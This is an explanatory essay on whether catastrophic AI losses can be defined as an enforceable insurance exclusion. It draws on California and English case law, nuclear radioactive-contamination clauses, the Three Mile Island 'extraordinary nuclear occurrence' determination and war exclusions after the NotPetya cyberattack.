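# Whether catastrophic AI can be defined as an excludable insurance peril

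## What an exclusion must do to be enforceable

An exclusion is a term in an insurance policy that removes cover for losses connected in a stated way with a stated cause. Insurers exclude nuclear contamination, war and epidemic disease from ordinary policies because a single such event could produce more claims than they could pay. AI now raises a similar worry because businesses let AI systems write software, approve payments and control equipment, and one failure or misuse could harm many policyholders at once.

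An insurer that wants to exclude an AI catastrophe needs a trigger, meaning the fact that it must establish before the exclusion applies. AI makes an awkward trigger because it is usually only one of several causes of a loss. An employee may have relied on its output, a vendor may have configured it badly, or an attacker may have fed it false instructions. Businesses also buy insurance to cover defects, outages and faulty updates, and they expect to keep that cover whether or not AI contributed to the failure. Whether anyone can write a trigger that excludes the catastrophe without also excluding these ordinary software failures depends first on how policies work and on what courts and regulators require of their wording.

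### How a policy fits together

A policy starts with an insuring grant, the insurer's promise to pay for certain losses. Exclusions remove some of those losses from cover. Write-backs, sometimes called carve-backs, restore part of the cover that an exclusion removes.

The home policy in the Supreme Court of California's *Julian v. Hartford Underwriters Insurance Company* (2005) has all of these layers. The grant insured a couple's house against "risks of direct physical loss". The exclusions removed earth movement (including landslides), water damage, and bad weather when it combined with certain other causes. A write-back then restored cover for any "ensuing loss" that no other term removed. In the usual example, an insurer that excludes bad workmanship will not pay to replace faulty wiring, but under an ensuing-loss write-back it will pay for a fire the wiring starts.

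Hartford's policy was what insurers call an all-risk or open-peril policy, which covers every physical loss that no exclusion removes. A named-peril policy covers only the causes on its list, such as fire, lightning and theft. An insurer that wants to avoid AI losses still needs an exclusion in this kind of policy, because it covers a fire whatever started it. If an AI controller overheats a kiln and the factory burns down, the fire insurer pays. Liability insurance, which applies when the policyholder is legally responsible for harm to somebody else, covers harm from the policyholder's carelessness, including carelessness with an AI system.

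### What makes something a peril

A peril is a cause of loss that a policy names as covered or excluded. In property insurance, the word suggests something physical. In *Garvey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (1989), a leading American authority on losses with several causes, the Supreme Court of California adopted a commentator's description of perils as "fortuitous, active, physical forces such as lightning, wind, and explosion". Bad advice from a language model may be fortuitous, but it is not an active, physical force.

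Kenneth Abraham argues in *Peril and Fortuity in Property and Liability Insurance* (2001) that because insurance policies are standard forms, courts should start from their language and treat judge-made rules as secondary. He is especially wary of supposed general rules about fortuity, the idea that insurance covers only accidental loss. If the policy has a provision on the point, he thinks courts should apply it. Applied to exclusions, this approach means that a peril is whatever the parties have defined as one. The term isn't limited to events like weather and fire, so it need not rule out AI.

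*Julian* shows how narrowly an insurer can define an excluded peril. Heavy rain set off a landslide, which sent a tree into a couple's house. Their Hartford policy covered rain damage in general but excluded weather that contributed to a landslide. The couple argued that rain was a covered peril and had caused the loss. The court treated rain that induces a landslide as a separate peril, which Hartford could exclude while still covering rain alone. By the same reasoning, an insurer could exclude AI in a particular combination of circumstances and otherwise cover it. But somebody would have to be able to recognise that combination afterwards about as confidently as Hartford's engineer could recognise a landslide by inspecting the slope.

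### Who has to prove what

In both American and English law, the policyholder must first show that the loss falls within the policy's grant of cover. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. The Supreme Court of California restated this rule in *Garvey* for both property and liability cover. A write-back, which restores some of the cover that an exclusion removes, can shift the burden back to the policyholder. In *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co.* (1998), a pollution exclusion did not apply to discharges that were "sudden and accidental", and the same court required the policyholder to prove that its discharge qualified. So an AI exclusion with a write-back for ordinary software failure would require a business in California to prove that its failure was ordinary.

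The insurer's burden of proof is heavier with AI than with most perils. Attribution (proving who or what caused a loss) may depend on system logs, model versions and prompts. The policyholder holds some of these records, a software vendor holds others, and the developer of the underlying model may hold the most important ones. The policyholder usually has a contractual duty to cooperate with the insurer, but the developer normally has no contract with the insurer.

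Mistakes are also expensive, at least in the United States. State Farm refused the Garveys' claim for a house extension that was pulling away from the main building, and a jury awarded them $47,000 in benefits and general damages plus $1 million in punitive damages. The award was overturned on appeal, but it gives some idea of what an American insurer risks when it refuses a claim on a doubtful exclusion. English law has no routine equivalent of such punitive damages.

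Unclear wording also counts against the insurer. If a phrase has two reasonable meanings, courts tend to choose the one that favours the policyholder, because the insurer wrote it and could have made it clearer. Lawyers call this reading against the drafter. "Artificial intelligence" is unclear in this way, since it could cover a chatbot, a fraud filter and a thermostat that learns its owner's habits, and a court in doubt would tend to read the exclusion as covering fewer of them.

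California courts generally read exclusions narrowly and grants of cover broadly, even where the wording is not ambiguous. English courts are less inclined to do this. In *Impact Funding Solutions v AIG Europe* (2016), a case about solicitors' professional insurance, the UK Supreme Court declined to start from a presumption that an exclusion should have a narrow meaning. Where an exclusion defines the extent of the cover, the court reads it like any other part of the contract. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives English consumers the benefit of the doubt, but a large company with a broker cannot expect as much help.

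### "Caused by" and "arising out of"

The few words in an exclusion that define the causal link between the loss and the excluded peril often decide the case. Suppose a bakery uses an AI program to book its deliveries. The program moves a flour delivery from noon to ten at night, and the driver breaks an ankle on a back step whose lamp the owner never repaired. The driver sues, and the bakery claims on its liability policy.

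If the policy excludes injury "caused by" artificial intelligence, the insurer will probably have to pay, because the dark step caused the fall and the program was only the reason the driver was there. The insurer has a credible argument if the policy instead excludes injury "arising out of" the use of artificial intelligence. Many courts accept a fairly loose connection under those words, and without the program no driver would have been on the step in the dark.

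Even the wider wording does not always exclude a loss. The Supreme Court of California decided *State Farm v. Partridge* in 1973 and recounts it in *Garvey*. A man had filed his pistol's trigger mechanism to give it a hair trigger. He then hunted jackrabbits at night from his moving car, and over rough ground the gun went off and injured his passenger. His home liability policy excluded injuries "arising out of the use" of a motor vehicle. The court still found the injury covered, because it was also caused by his filing of the trigger, a separate negligent act that the policy covered. On that reasoning, the bakery might recover under the wider wording, since the broken lamp had nothing to do with the program.

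The English Court of Appeal reached nearly the opposite rule in the same year, in *Wayne Tank and Pump v Employers' Liability Assurance*. An engineering firm had installed equipment for handling hot wax in a factory. The pipework was unsuitable, somebody switched the heating on and left it unattended overnight, and the factory burned down. The firm's liability policy excluded damage caused by the condition of goods the firm supplied. The judges considered the defective equipment the dominant cause. They added that if the equipment and the unattended heating had been equal causes, the exclusion would still have defeated the claim, because the insurer had bargained not to pay for damage caused by the equipment.

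This difference matters a good deal for AI, which rarely causes harm alone. If AI and a human blunder contributed equally to an accident, an English liability insurer with an AI exclusion would expect to win. A Californian one might lose if the blunder was independent of the AI, which the parties would probably dispute. An employee who fails to check an AI system's output is careless about the AI itself, so that blunder seems less independent than the filed trigger or the broken lamp.

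Under a third rule, which California applies to property insurance, the predominant cause of a loss determines whether all of it is covered or excluded. The *Garvey* court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether earth movement or the builder's negligence was the predominant cause. Juries can make that judgment about soil and concrete, but two reasonable juries could easily disagree about whether the predominant cause was a model's output, a vendor's configuration or an operator's decision.

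Some insurers try to avoid the argument with an anti-concurrent causation clause, which excludes a loss "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently or in any sequence". The insurer then only has to show that the excluded peril contributed to the loss, however important the other causes were.

### Illusory cover and the approval of forms

That last clause would appeal to an insurer worried about AI, and most American states enforce it largely as written. California does not enforce it when it would defeat a claim whose predominant cause is a covered peril. The difficulty, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Julian*, is that the history of a loss usually includes some excluded factor. The court drew on *Howell v. State Farm* (1990), in which a slope slid after fire had stripped it and rain had weakened it. The appeal judges in *Howell* warned that enforcing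 the clause in full could turn an "all-risk" policy into a "no-risk" one.

This is the objection that an exclusion makes cover illusory, meaning that the customer pays a premium but the insurer can nearly always find a reason not to pay a claim. The objection to AI exclusions grows stronger every year as AI becomes more widely used. Once AI has written part of the code in most business software, an insurer could trace a large share of losses to it, and a clause that excludes every loss to which AI contributed in any way would start to resemble the one in *Howell*. *Julian* is also encouraging for insurers, because Hartford won. The court rejected sweeping causal language but accepted a specific, clearly described peril.

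The Californian rule rests on a state statute and concerns property insurance, so it does not apply everywhere. English judges treat the same complaint as a matter of interpretation. They resist a reading that would leave the policy with no meaningful cover, but they have no general power to strike down a clear commercial exclusion just because it is harsh.

American insurers generally file their policy forms, including exclusions, with state insurance departments. Some states require approval before an insurer uses a form, others allow use on filing, and the "surplus lines" market for unusual risks is exempt from most of these rules. Insurers have already filed exclusions for AI, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges state commissioners to convene a working group before the current templates become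 entrenched. Britain has no comparable system of prior approval. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises how firms design and sell insurance, but leaves commercial parties to negotiate most of their own exclusions.

### Silent AI, accumulation and the part worth removing

Many current policies neither grant nor exclude cover for AI losses. Insurers call the resulting exposure "silent AI", after "silent cyber", the hacking losses that arose under property and liability policies whose drafters had never considered them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that silent AI is the harder problem. Silent cyber disputes are usually about whether a cyber event is part of some other kind of loss. With AI, the parties may disagree about whether the system was the cause of the loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part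 of the background.

In July 2019, Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, issued a bulletin requiring every policy either to cover cyber losses expressly or to exclude them, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. The requirement applied first to property damage and later to liability and reinsurance. It addressed "silent cyber", the problem of policies that neither expressly covered nor excluded such losses. A similar requirement for AI would remove the same ambiguity, but insurers would still have to define which losses an AI exclusion applies to.

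The simplest exclusion removes all AI losses from coverage, and some insurers have begun to use one. But most AI risks are ones that insurers want to cover, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong price or a scheduling tool double-booking a warehouse. These losses are moderate and happen to different customers at different times, so premiums can cover them. Insurers fear accumulation, in which one cause produces losses on many policies at once.

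If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance in any year of a $1 million loss, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $3.1 million, and a year that costs more than $20 million is very rare. If all 1,000 customers instead rely on one system and fail together or not at all, the expected cost is still $10 million a year, but on average the insurer pays nothing in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and $1 billion in the other. It collects the same average premium but needs vastly more capital to stay solvent.

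A limit on each policy does not solve this, since a thousand customers can all reach their limits in the same week. Leung and colleagues list independence of losses and a bounded maximum loss among the conditions that make a risk insurable. They also cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, who has argued that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but cannot readily price the risk of an AI provider's mistake spreading to many companies.

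Data are scarce even for the smaller losses. EconoFact notes that insurers often lack reliable records of AI incidents to predict the risk. The available cover has also been small compared with the possible claims. In 2025 Semafor put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at perhaps $300 million, though the figure was disputed.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed publicly for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026. In its registration statement (Form S-1), the company warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Insurers may lack expertise as well as money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).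 Anthropic says its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted by Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to compensate others without limit) and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

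Companies write these risk factors partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The warning about capacity describes something that might happen, and it doesn't estimate the harm or how much insurers could bear. Still, Anthropic chose to tell investors that the worst case may not be insurable, even though it would benefit from calling its products insurable.

Here, a catastrophic AI loss means a loss to which an AI system materially contributes and which is too large or too correlated for private insurers to carry. This definition describes what insurers want to exclude, but it makes a poor trigger for an exclusion. An adjuster handling a bakery's $40,000 claim sees the same broken ordering system whether the failure affected one bakery or a hundred thousand. The evidence that the loss is catastrophic lies outside the claim and may take months to emerge. The drafter therefore has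 to base the exclusion on some other fact that reliably accompanies catastrophic losses and is absent from ordinary ones.

### The four requirements

The rules on proof, causation and illusory cover, together with the insurer's reason for wanting the exclusion, yield four requirements for that fact:

1. The trigger must be observable. It has to be something that people on opposite sides of a claim could both check, such as an instrument reading or an official declaration. "The model behaved dangerously" is a judgment, and each side will hire an expert to make it.
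2. It must be provable with evidence available at claim time. The insurer carries the burden and has to accept or refuse the claim long before any full investigation of a large AI failure is likely to finish. A fact that only the model's developer could establish is of little use unless the developer must disclose it.
3. It must be narrow enough to leave ordinary losses covered. The test is the failed update or the mispriced order, which should stay insured even if AI wrote the update or set the price.
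4. It must be acceptable to courts and regulators. Judges have to be able to apply the words without reading them down to almost nothing, and where a regulator reviews the form, it has to let the insurer use it.

An exclusion has to meet all four requirements, but wording that helps meet one can make another harder to meet. "Any use of artificial intelligence" is comparatively easy to observe and prove, but excluding it removes coverage for the mispriced order as well as the catastrophe. An exclusion for "a loss beyond the capacity of the insurance industry" would leave the order covered, but nobody could prove from the bakery's file that it applied.

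## The radioactive contamination exclusion

Almost every ordinary property and liability policy excludes nuclear loss. In *Radioactive contamination and nuclear exclusions*, Rolf Tolle (2007) told Lloyd's underwriters what the market expected of them on these clauses. A technician can check for the exclusion's trigger with a hand-held meter.

### The property clause

London insurers commonly attach to American property policies a clause called NMA 1191, named after the Non-Marine Association, the body of Lloyd's underwriters that issued it. The clause excludes loss arising directly or indirectly from nuclear reaction, nuclear radiation or radioactive contamination, however caused. The Lloyd's Market Association's *T3 LMA3030* (2006), a form for insuring property against terrorism, uses the same wording and adds nuclear detonation.

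A nuclear reaction splits or fuses atomic nuclei, and its heat or blast can wreck a building. Nuclear radiation is the particles and energy that nuclei give off. It can spoil goods without leaving radioactive material behind, as when a strong source fogs photographic film in a warehouse. Radioactive contamination is the presence of radioactive material where it should not be, and it can make an undamaged building unusable until someone cleans it.

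The words "directly or indirectly" broaden the causal link that the exclusion covers. "However caused", which appears in American forms, goes further and removes most of the argument about blame. The insurer does not have to find out whether an earthquake, a careless technician or a saboteur released the material. (California's predominant cause rule for property losses might still give a policyholder an argument.) The phrase works because the contamination is part of the damage itself, and an adjuster can find it at the property. AI is usually an earlier cause of the damage rather than part of it, so an insurer that excluded AI "however caused" would still have to prove that AI had contributed to the fire or the failed payment.

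The exclusion has a separate rule for fire because most property policies cover fire. If a nuclear reaction starts a fire and the policy insures fire, NMA 1191 leaves the direct fire damage covered but excludes any contamination that the fire spreads. PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Exclusion Clauses In Property Insurance Forms* (2012) describes a similar exception for fire in most American inland marine forms, which mainly insure movable property. The same split applies when the fire comes first. If a fire in a hospital basement cracks open a radioactive source, the insurer pays for the burned ceiling but not for decontaminating the ward above it.

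That second result removes part of the cover a fire policy would otherwise provide, and in some American states the legislature prescribes the fire policy. Arizona therefore passed a law, *Loss or damage caused by nuclear reaction, or nuclear radiation*, that authorises insurers to exclude nuclear loss from the state's standard fire policy even when an insured peril led to it. The law also lets them sell the excluded cover as an addition to the policy.

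### Definitions borrowed from statute

NMA 1256 is the liability counterpart and follows an American wording, the broad-form nuclear exclusion. Liability claims can come from harm far from the policyholder's premises, so the clause has to identify nuclear activities as well as nuclear damage.

Law Insider's *Common use of Nuclear Exclusion Clause in Contracts* reproduces a typical American version. It excludes injury or damage that the policyholder is also covered for under a policy from a nuclear insurance pool, a group of insurers that share nuclear risks. The exclusion still applies after claims have exhausted the pool policy, so the ordinary policy does not cover the remaining losses from a very large accident. The clause also excludes harm from the hazardous properties of nuclear material if the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires anyone to carry financial protection, usually insurance,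 against that harm. An adjuster can check most of these conditions from documents.

The definition of nuclear material comes from Congress. A liability form from Allianz (2002) defines it as source material, special nuclear material or byproduct material, and gives those terms the meaning they have in the 1954 Act or any law that amends it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, the federal regulations on nuclear insurance, define special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium-233, enriched uranium and any other material the Commission adds. The exclusion can therefore expand without anyone redrafting the policy.

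The regulations also include a specimen policy for nuclear sites, which defines a "nuclear facility" partly by the weight of material held there. Equipment for processing special nuclear material counts if the policyholder has held more than 25 grams of plutonium or uranium-233 on the premises, or more than 250 grams of uranium-235. Once the amount is known, no expert opinion is needed to decide whether it exceeds the limit.

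Even so, drafters have to update the definitions. In July 2025 the London market issued the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA5621 Nuclear Energy Risks Exclusion* (2025), which excludes cover for nuclear material and for property in the high-radioactivity zone of a nuclear installation. For reactors, the second exclusion can begin with fuel loading, first criticality (the first self-sustaining chain reaction) or "first plasma initiation", which applies only to fusion machines. According to Steven Dennis of the association, the drafters stayed close to an older clause but amended its definitions of nuclear material and nuclear reactor. Drafters would have to revise a definition of AI based on its technical features far more often, because reactor designs change slowly and their builders need licences.

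### Who takes the excluded loss

An exclusion this broad is tolerable partly because somebody else insures the losses it excludes. Cristian Trout writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that American utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and promised government money for losses above that coverage. Insurers responded by forming a pool, American Nuclear Insurers.

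All commercial nuclear power operators in the United States buy the pool's facility policy, according to American Nuclear Insurers. The policy covers liability for injury and offsite property damage from nuclear material at the plant or in transit to or from it. Under the specimen wording in the federal regulations, it insures anyone legally responsible for the harm except the federal government. If a faulty valve causes an accident, the valve's manufacturer can rely on the plant's policy, so the manufacturer's own liability insurer can exclude the accident without leaving the neighbours uncompensated.

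The operator of a large power reactor must carry $500 million of this first layer of cover. If claims exceed that, the other operators also contribute, each paying up to $158,026,000 per reactor for an incident, but no more than $24,714,000 in one year. The U.S. Code (2018) sets the basic charge at $95.8 million and adjusts it for inflation. The United States has a little over ninety such reactors, so the second layer comes to about $15 billion.

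Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, thinks the pool has priced its share of the risk well. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in every 20,000. Later accident records fit the insurers' estimate better. Trout also acknowledges that the insurers had an advantage, because their policy limits protect them from a truly catastrophic claim.

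The ordinary insurer's exclusion is one part of a larger arrangement, and Congress designed much of the rest. An AI exclusion without such an arrangement might be just as clear and still leave victims with nobody to pay them.

### Isotopes, transformers and sunlight

Hospitals, laboratories and factories use radioactive material every day, and most of it has little to do with reactors. A broad exclusion can unintentionally leave these users without cover for losses involving that material.

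A common marine clause, If's *Institute Radioactive Contamination, Chemical, Biological, Bio-Chemical and Electromagnetic Weapons Exclusion Clause* (2003), contains a write-back for some radioactive isotopes. Its fourth limb, in the copy from EFU Insurance, excludes the hazardous properties of any radioactive matter, but makes an exception for isotopes, other than nuclear fuel, that people are preparing, carrying, storing or using for commercial, agricultural, medical and similar purposes. The aviation market's *Nuclear Risks Exclusion Clause* instead makes some of the cover it restores for radioactive cargo depend on the measured level of contamination.

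American businesses can also buy back some of the cover. PropertyCasualty360's *Radioactive Contamination Coverage* (2018) describes an endorsement, in a limited and a broad form, for contamination from material kept at the insured premises. It does not cover material on its way to a dump, and it does not apply if there is a reactor or a nuclear fuel element on the premises, even if someone else operates it. An isotope laboratory with neither on its premises can therefore insure against a spill, but a reactor operator has to use the nuclear pool.

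These provisions can leave gaps in coverage between them. Iso-Tex, a Texas company, stored radioactive medical waste on its premises, and people living nearby sued over deaths and injuries and won a $7 million judgment. The company's general liability policy contained both the broad-form nuclear exclusion and an "absolute" pollution exclusion. In *The Constitution State Insurance Company v. Iso-Tex Inc*, Judge Edith Jones (1995) explained that the nuclear exclusion did not apply because the waste was not the type of nuclear material it described and the site was not a nuclear facility. But the waste was a contaminant, so the pollution exclusion defeated the claim. The nuclear pool's members had also refused to pay under a separate policy, and they won a court declaration that it did not cover Iso-Tex, as Judge Schwarzer recorded in a related case.

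The borrowed definitions kept a reactor exclusion from applying to hospital waste, as their drafters intended, but Iso-Tex still got no money. An earlier version of its policy had used a much blunter nuclear exclusion, which named isotopes and every element with an atomic number above 83. Iso-Tex argued that the insurer must have meant to cover the risk when it dropped that wording, but the court refused to look outside a clause it considered clear. A carefully drafted AI exclusion could likewise leave a policyholder without cover if a cyber or professional services exclusion elsewhere in the policy applied to the same loss.

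A loosely worded exclusion can apply to more than radioactive matter. In *Hammond Power Solutions, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company*, a 2025 federal appeals decision (FindLaw), a couple alleged that electromagnetic fields from transformers next to their bedroom had given one of them cancer. Hammond, the manufacturer, had a policy with a "Radioactive Matter Exclusion" that also mentioned exposure to "any form of radiation". Both sides agreed that electromagnetic fields are radiation, so the insurer won. Hammond objected that the same reading would exclude sunburn, lightning strikes and microwave burns. The judges were not convinced that those results would be absurd, and they only had to rule on transformers. They pointed out that the insurer could have limited the clause to radiation from radioactive matter, but had not.

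A home insurer cited an exclusion of natural and man-made radiation when it refused to pay for siding that sunlight had warped, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Warped Siding and Solar Energy* (2014).

The case of Hammond Power's transformers is probably the best warning among the nuclear cases for anyone drafting an AI exclusion. The settled scientific meaning of "radiation" caused the problem because it includes much that has nothing to do with nuclear accidents. "Any form of artificial intelligence" would be at least as broad, and its meaning would be much less settled.

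Even when no one disputes the measurement, the parties can still disagree about what the insurer owes. CMS's *Property damage insurance* describes an English steelworks that accidentally melted a plutonium source along with its scrap metal. The owner had bought an extension for radioactive contamination, but the judge held that "loss" in the policy meant physical loss and did not include the cost of disposing of the contaminated slag.

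### What counted as extraordinary at Three Mile Island

None of these exclusions depends on how bad the accident was, so a contaminated laboratory bench can trigger one just as a meltdown can. American law does define a nuclear catastrophe, but it uses the definition to decide what plaintiffs must prove. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", people who sue over the accident no longer have to prove negligence, though they still have to prove their injury, its cause and the amount of their loss.

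The definition has two parts, and the Commission must find that an accident meets both. Under section 140.84 of its regulations, there must have been a substantial release or substantial radiation outside the site. The Commission can find this if someone offsite received, or could have received, more than one of these doses:

| Part of the body | Dose (rem) |
|---|---|
| Whole body | 20 |
| Bone marrow | 20 |
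| Thyroid | 30 |
| Other organs or tissues | 30 |
| Skin | 60 |

Ground contamination can also meet this part of the test. The contamination must result from a release from a plant, cover at least 100 square metres offsite, and exceed a set level, such as 4 millirads an hour of beta or gamma radiation on most land outside the operator's control.

Section 140.85 concerns damage. It requires one of the following:

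- the death or hospitalisation within 30 days of at least five people offsite, with clinical evidence of physical injury from the material
- offsite damage of $2.5 million to one person or $5 million in total
- damage of at least $5,000 to each of 50 or more people, and at least $1 million altogether

The regulations state that the radiation figures are legal thresholds and should not be read as the point at which radiation starts to harm people.

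On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered heavy damage and released radioactive material. The governor advised some people within five miles to leave. In its *Determination* (1980), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance" but found that it did not meet the radiation test.

The Commission's staff had made assumptions that favoured the residents. They imagined a person who always moved to wherever the radiation was highest, and they added a margin for measurement error. Even so, the doses they projected from actual measurements would have had to be 14 times higher to reach the whole-body threshold and 6.6 times higher to reach the skin threshold. The most exposed real person had probably received about 75 millirem, less than 0.5% of the whole-body threshold.

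Lawyers for the residents proposed a different hypothetical person, a child who stayed downwind at the edge of the site through all 43 days of iodine releases. They argued that this child's thyroid dose would meet the test. The Commission called the scenario unrealistic. It also said that it treated the thresholds as a guide and would have accepted reasonable calculations in the tens of rem. Applying the numerical test still required a judgment about where the hypothetical person was standing.

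The Commission made no finding on damage. Residents were claiming for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, and the Commission doubted that Congress had meant to include losses not caused by a substantial release. But William Travers (2000) reported in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* that insurers and others had by then paid out more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs, which is more than fourteen times the $5 million threshold. The accident seems to have been catastrophic financially but nowhere near catastrophic in the radiation it released.

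The people who wrote the test in the 1960s expected a sudden, large release and did not plan for an accident that mainly caused fear and evacuation. In 1985 the Commission proposed lowering the whole-body threshold to 5 rem, among other options, but the 27 comments it received showed no clear support for any one version. Travers, then the agency's executive director for operations, recommended dropping the idea, partly because 5 rem was close to the dose the rules allowed nuclear workers. In *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), Public Citizen protested that the agency had taken two decades to answer its petition. The original determination had come more than a year after the accident, although Congress had wanted a quick decision so that victims could be compensated sooner.

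People could measure or estimate the release reasonably well. The main difficulty was agreeing on how much of it made an accident extraordinary and which losses to count. An AI exclusion that applied only to catastrophes would need a similar threshold, whether the policy set it or an official did, as the US Treasury does when it certifies an act of terrorism. It would also lack a unit as convenient as the rem, which measures radiation dose.

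### The nuclear exclusion and the four requirements

Both the insurer and the policyholder can observe the trigger by having a technician measure the radiation or by looking up the site's licence. It can usually be proved at claim time too, because contamination stays in place long enough for an adjuster to find it. Iso-Tex's insurers knew almost at once that the waste was radioactive, and they argued in court over what the policies called it.

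The exclusion's breadth depends on its wording, as Hammond Power discovered. The better clauses leave ordinary losses covered, which is easy to do because most policyholders never handle nuclear material. A bakery loses almost no coverage when its insurer excludes reactors and everything that comes out of them. The insurer can therefore exclude small nuclear losses along with large ones and avoid the question that occupied the Commission for a year. But if the bakery uses AI to run its ordering, payroll and ovens, an AI exclusion of the same design would remove much of its coverage.

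Courts and regulators have accepted the exclusion partly because of the laws and insurance arrangements that support it. Arizona's legislature authorised it, federal regulations supply many of its definitions, and a pool insures the liability that ordinary policies leave out. An insurer could imitate the definitions fairly easily in an AI exclusion, but it could not create a comparable licensing system or liability scheme by itself.

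## The war exclusion after the NotPetya cyberattack

To show that an act was hostile and apply a war exclusion, an insurer has to establish who acted, on whose authority and sometimes for what purpose. An adjuster cannot measure these facts at the damaged property the way they can measure radiation. Insurers have excluded war since the eighteenth century, and for most of that time the use of armies made these facts fairly plain. They are seldom plain after a cyberattack, because governments carry out such attacks secretly, in peacetime, and often with the same tools that criminals use.

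### Merck's 40,000 computers

On June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through company networks. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the largest oil producer. Attackers had broken into the Ukrainian firm behind M.E.Doc, a program that businesses used to send tax data to the government, and had hidden the malware in the program's routine updates. NotPetya encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand. The American drugmaker Merck ran M.E.Doc on a server in Ukraine. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end.

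Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion after the attack, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). Its all-risk property policies expressly covered the corruption of computer data. The insurers relied on an exclusion for loss "caused by hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agent. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that the attackers were very likely working for Russia. Many of the insurers settled, but eight were still disputing $699,475,000 when the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court decided *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023).

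The insurers argued that "hostile" should have its broadest dictionary meaning, so that the exclusion would apply to any government act that reflected ill will or a desire to harm. The judges held that the exclusion required military action. New Jersey courts, like California's, read exclusions narrowly, and the judges thought they would have to stretch "hostile" to its limit to cover an attack on a civilian software firm and its civilian customers. The trial judge had also noted that insurers knew about state cyberattacks but had left their wording virtually unchanged for years.

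The appeal judges reviewed older cases on whether a loss came from a hostile act. In one, a parachute flare drifted onto a milk-processing plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War and burned it down. Nobody identified the aircraft, but the exclusion applied because the surrounding fighting made it obvious that someone had dropped the flare as part of a military operation. In another, two merchant ships collided in a wartime convoy. They were sailing together because of the war, but bad navigation caused the collision, so it was not a war loss.

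NotPetya did not occur in such a setting, and the court never decided who had launched it. The parties disputed whether Russia was responsible, but the exclusion would have failed even if the insurers had proved that it was. The judges also declined to say which cyberattacks might qualify as hostile. The insurers appealed to the state's Supreme Court, where business groups filed the National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023) in October 2023. The parties settled on confidential terms in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and before the Supreme Court ruled.

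### Bateman's objections

Early in the Merck case, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, urged insurers to stop using traditional war exclusions for cyber claims. His *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* (2020) accepts that investigators have become good at tracing cyberattacks, but warns that their results vary greatly from case to case and often don't answer the question that matters under an insurance policy.

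Security firms usually identify a hacking group by its habits and label it without learning the members' names or which agency employs them. One firm found that a group it called APT41 spied for China and also stole money, possibly for itself. An insurer that traced an attack to APT41 would still have to show that the Chinese state had directed that particular attack.

Governments have better evidence, but they keep much of it classified and publicly attribute few attacks. When they do name a culprit, people may not believe them. Many outside experts doubted the American government when it blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014. President Obama called that attack "cybervandalism", partly to avoid harming Sony's insurance claims. If large payouts depend on official statements, officials may choose their words with the payouts in mind.

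Hostility is no easier to prove, because until the last moment a hacker who plans to steal files may act just like one who plans to destroy them. Some choose between the two only after months inside a network.

Bateman also thinks the exclusion removes the wrong losses. State hackers have caused many of the most expensive incidents, which are the ones large companies most want to insure. Yet a criminal gang or a faulty software update could cause losses on the same scale, and a war exclusion would not apply to either. NotPetya cost an estimated $10 billion, of which insurance covered about $3 billion. The insurance industry has modelled a worse malware outbreak that could cost up to $193 billion.

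Bateman proposes an exclusion for cyber catastrophes that applies regardless of who caused them. It would cover only serious, lasting or more than local disruption of services whose failure could threaten life or the functioning of society. A separate and much narrower war exclusion could apply to cyber losses inside areas of actual fighting. Bateman judges that NotPetya did not disrupt such essential services, so it would not trigger the catastrophe exclusion. He wants insurers to cover events of NotPetya's size.

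### Lloyd's makes an exclusion compulsory

In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which drafts model wordings for insurers at Lloyd's, published four clauses for cyber policies, LMA 5564 to 5567, which relied heavily on governments to attribute attacks. Under the original LMA 5567, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, the main factor in attribution was whether the government of the country containing the affected computers blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on its own reasonable inference and did not have to pay the claim. If the government took unreasonably long or stayed silent, the insurer had to prove attribution with other available evidence.

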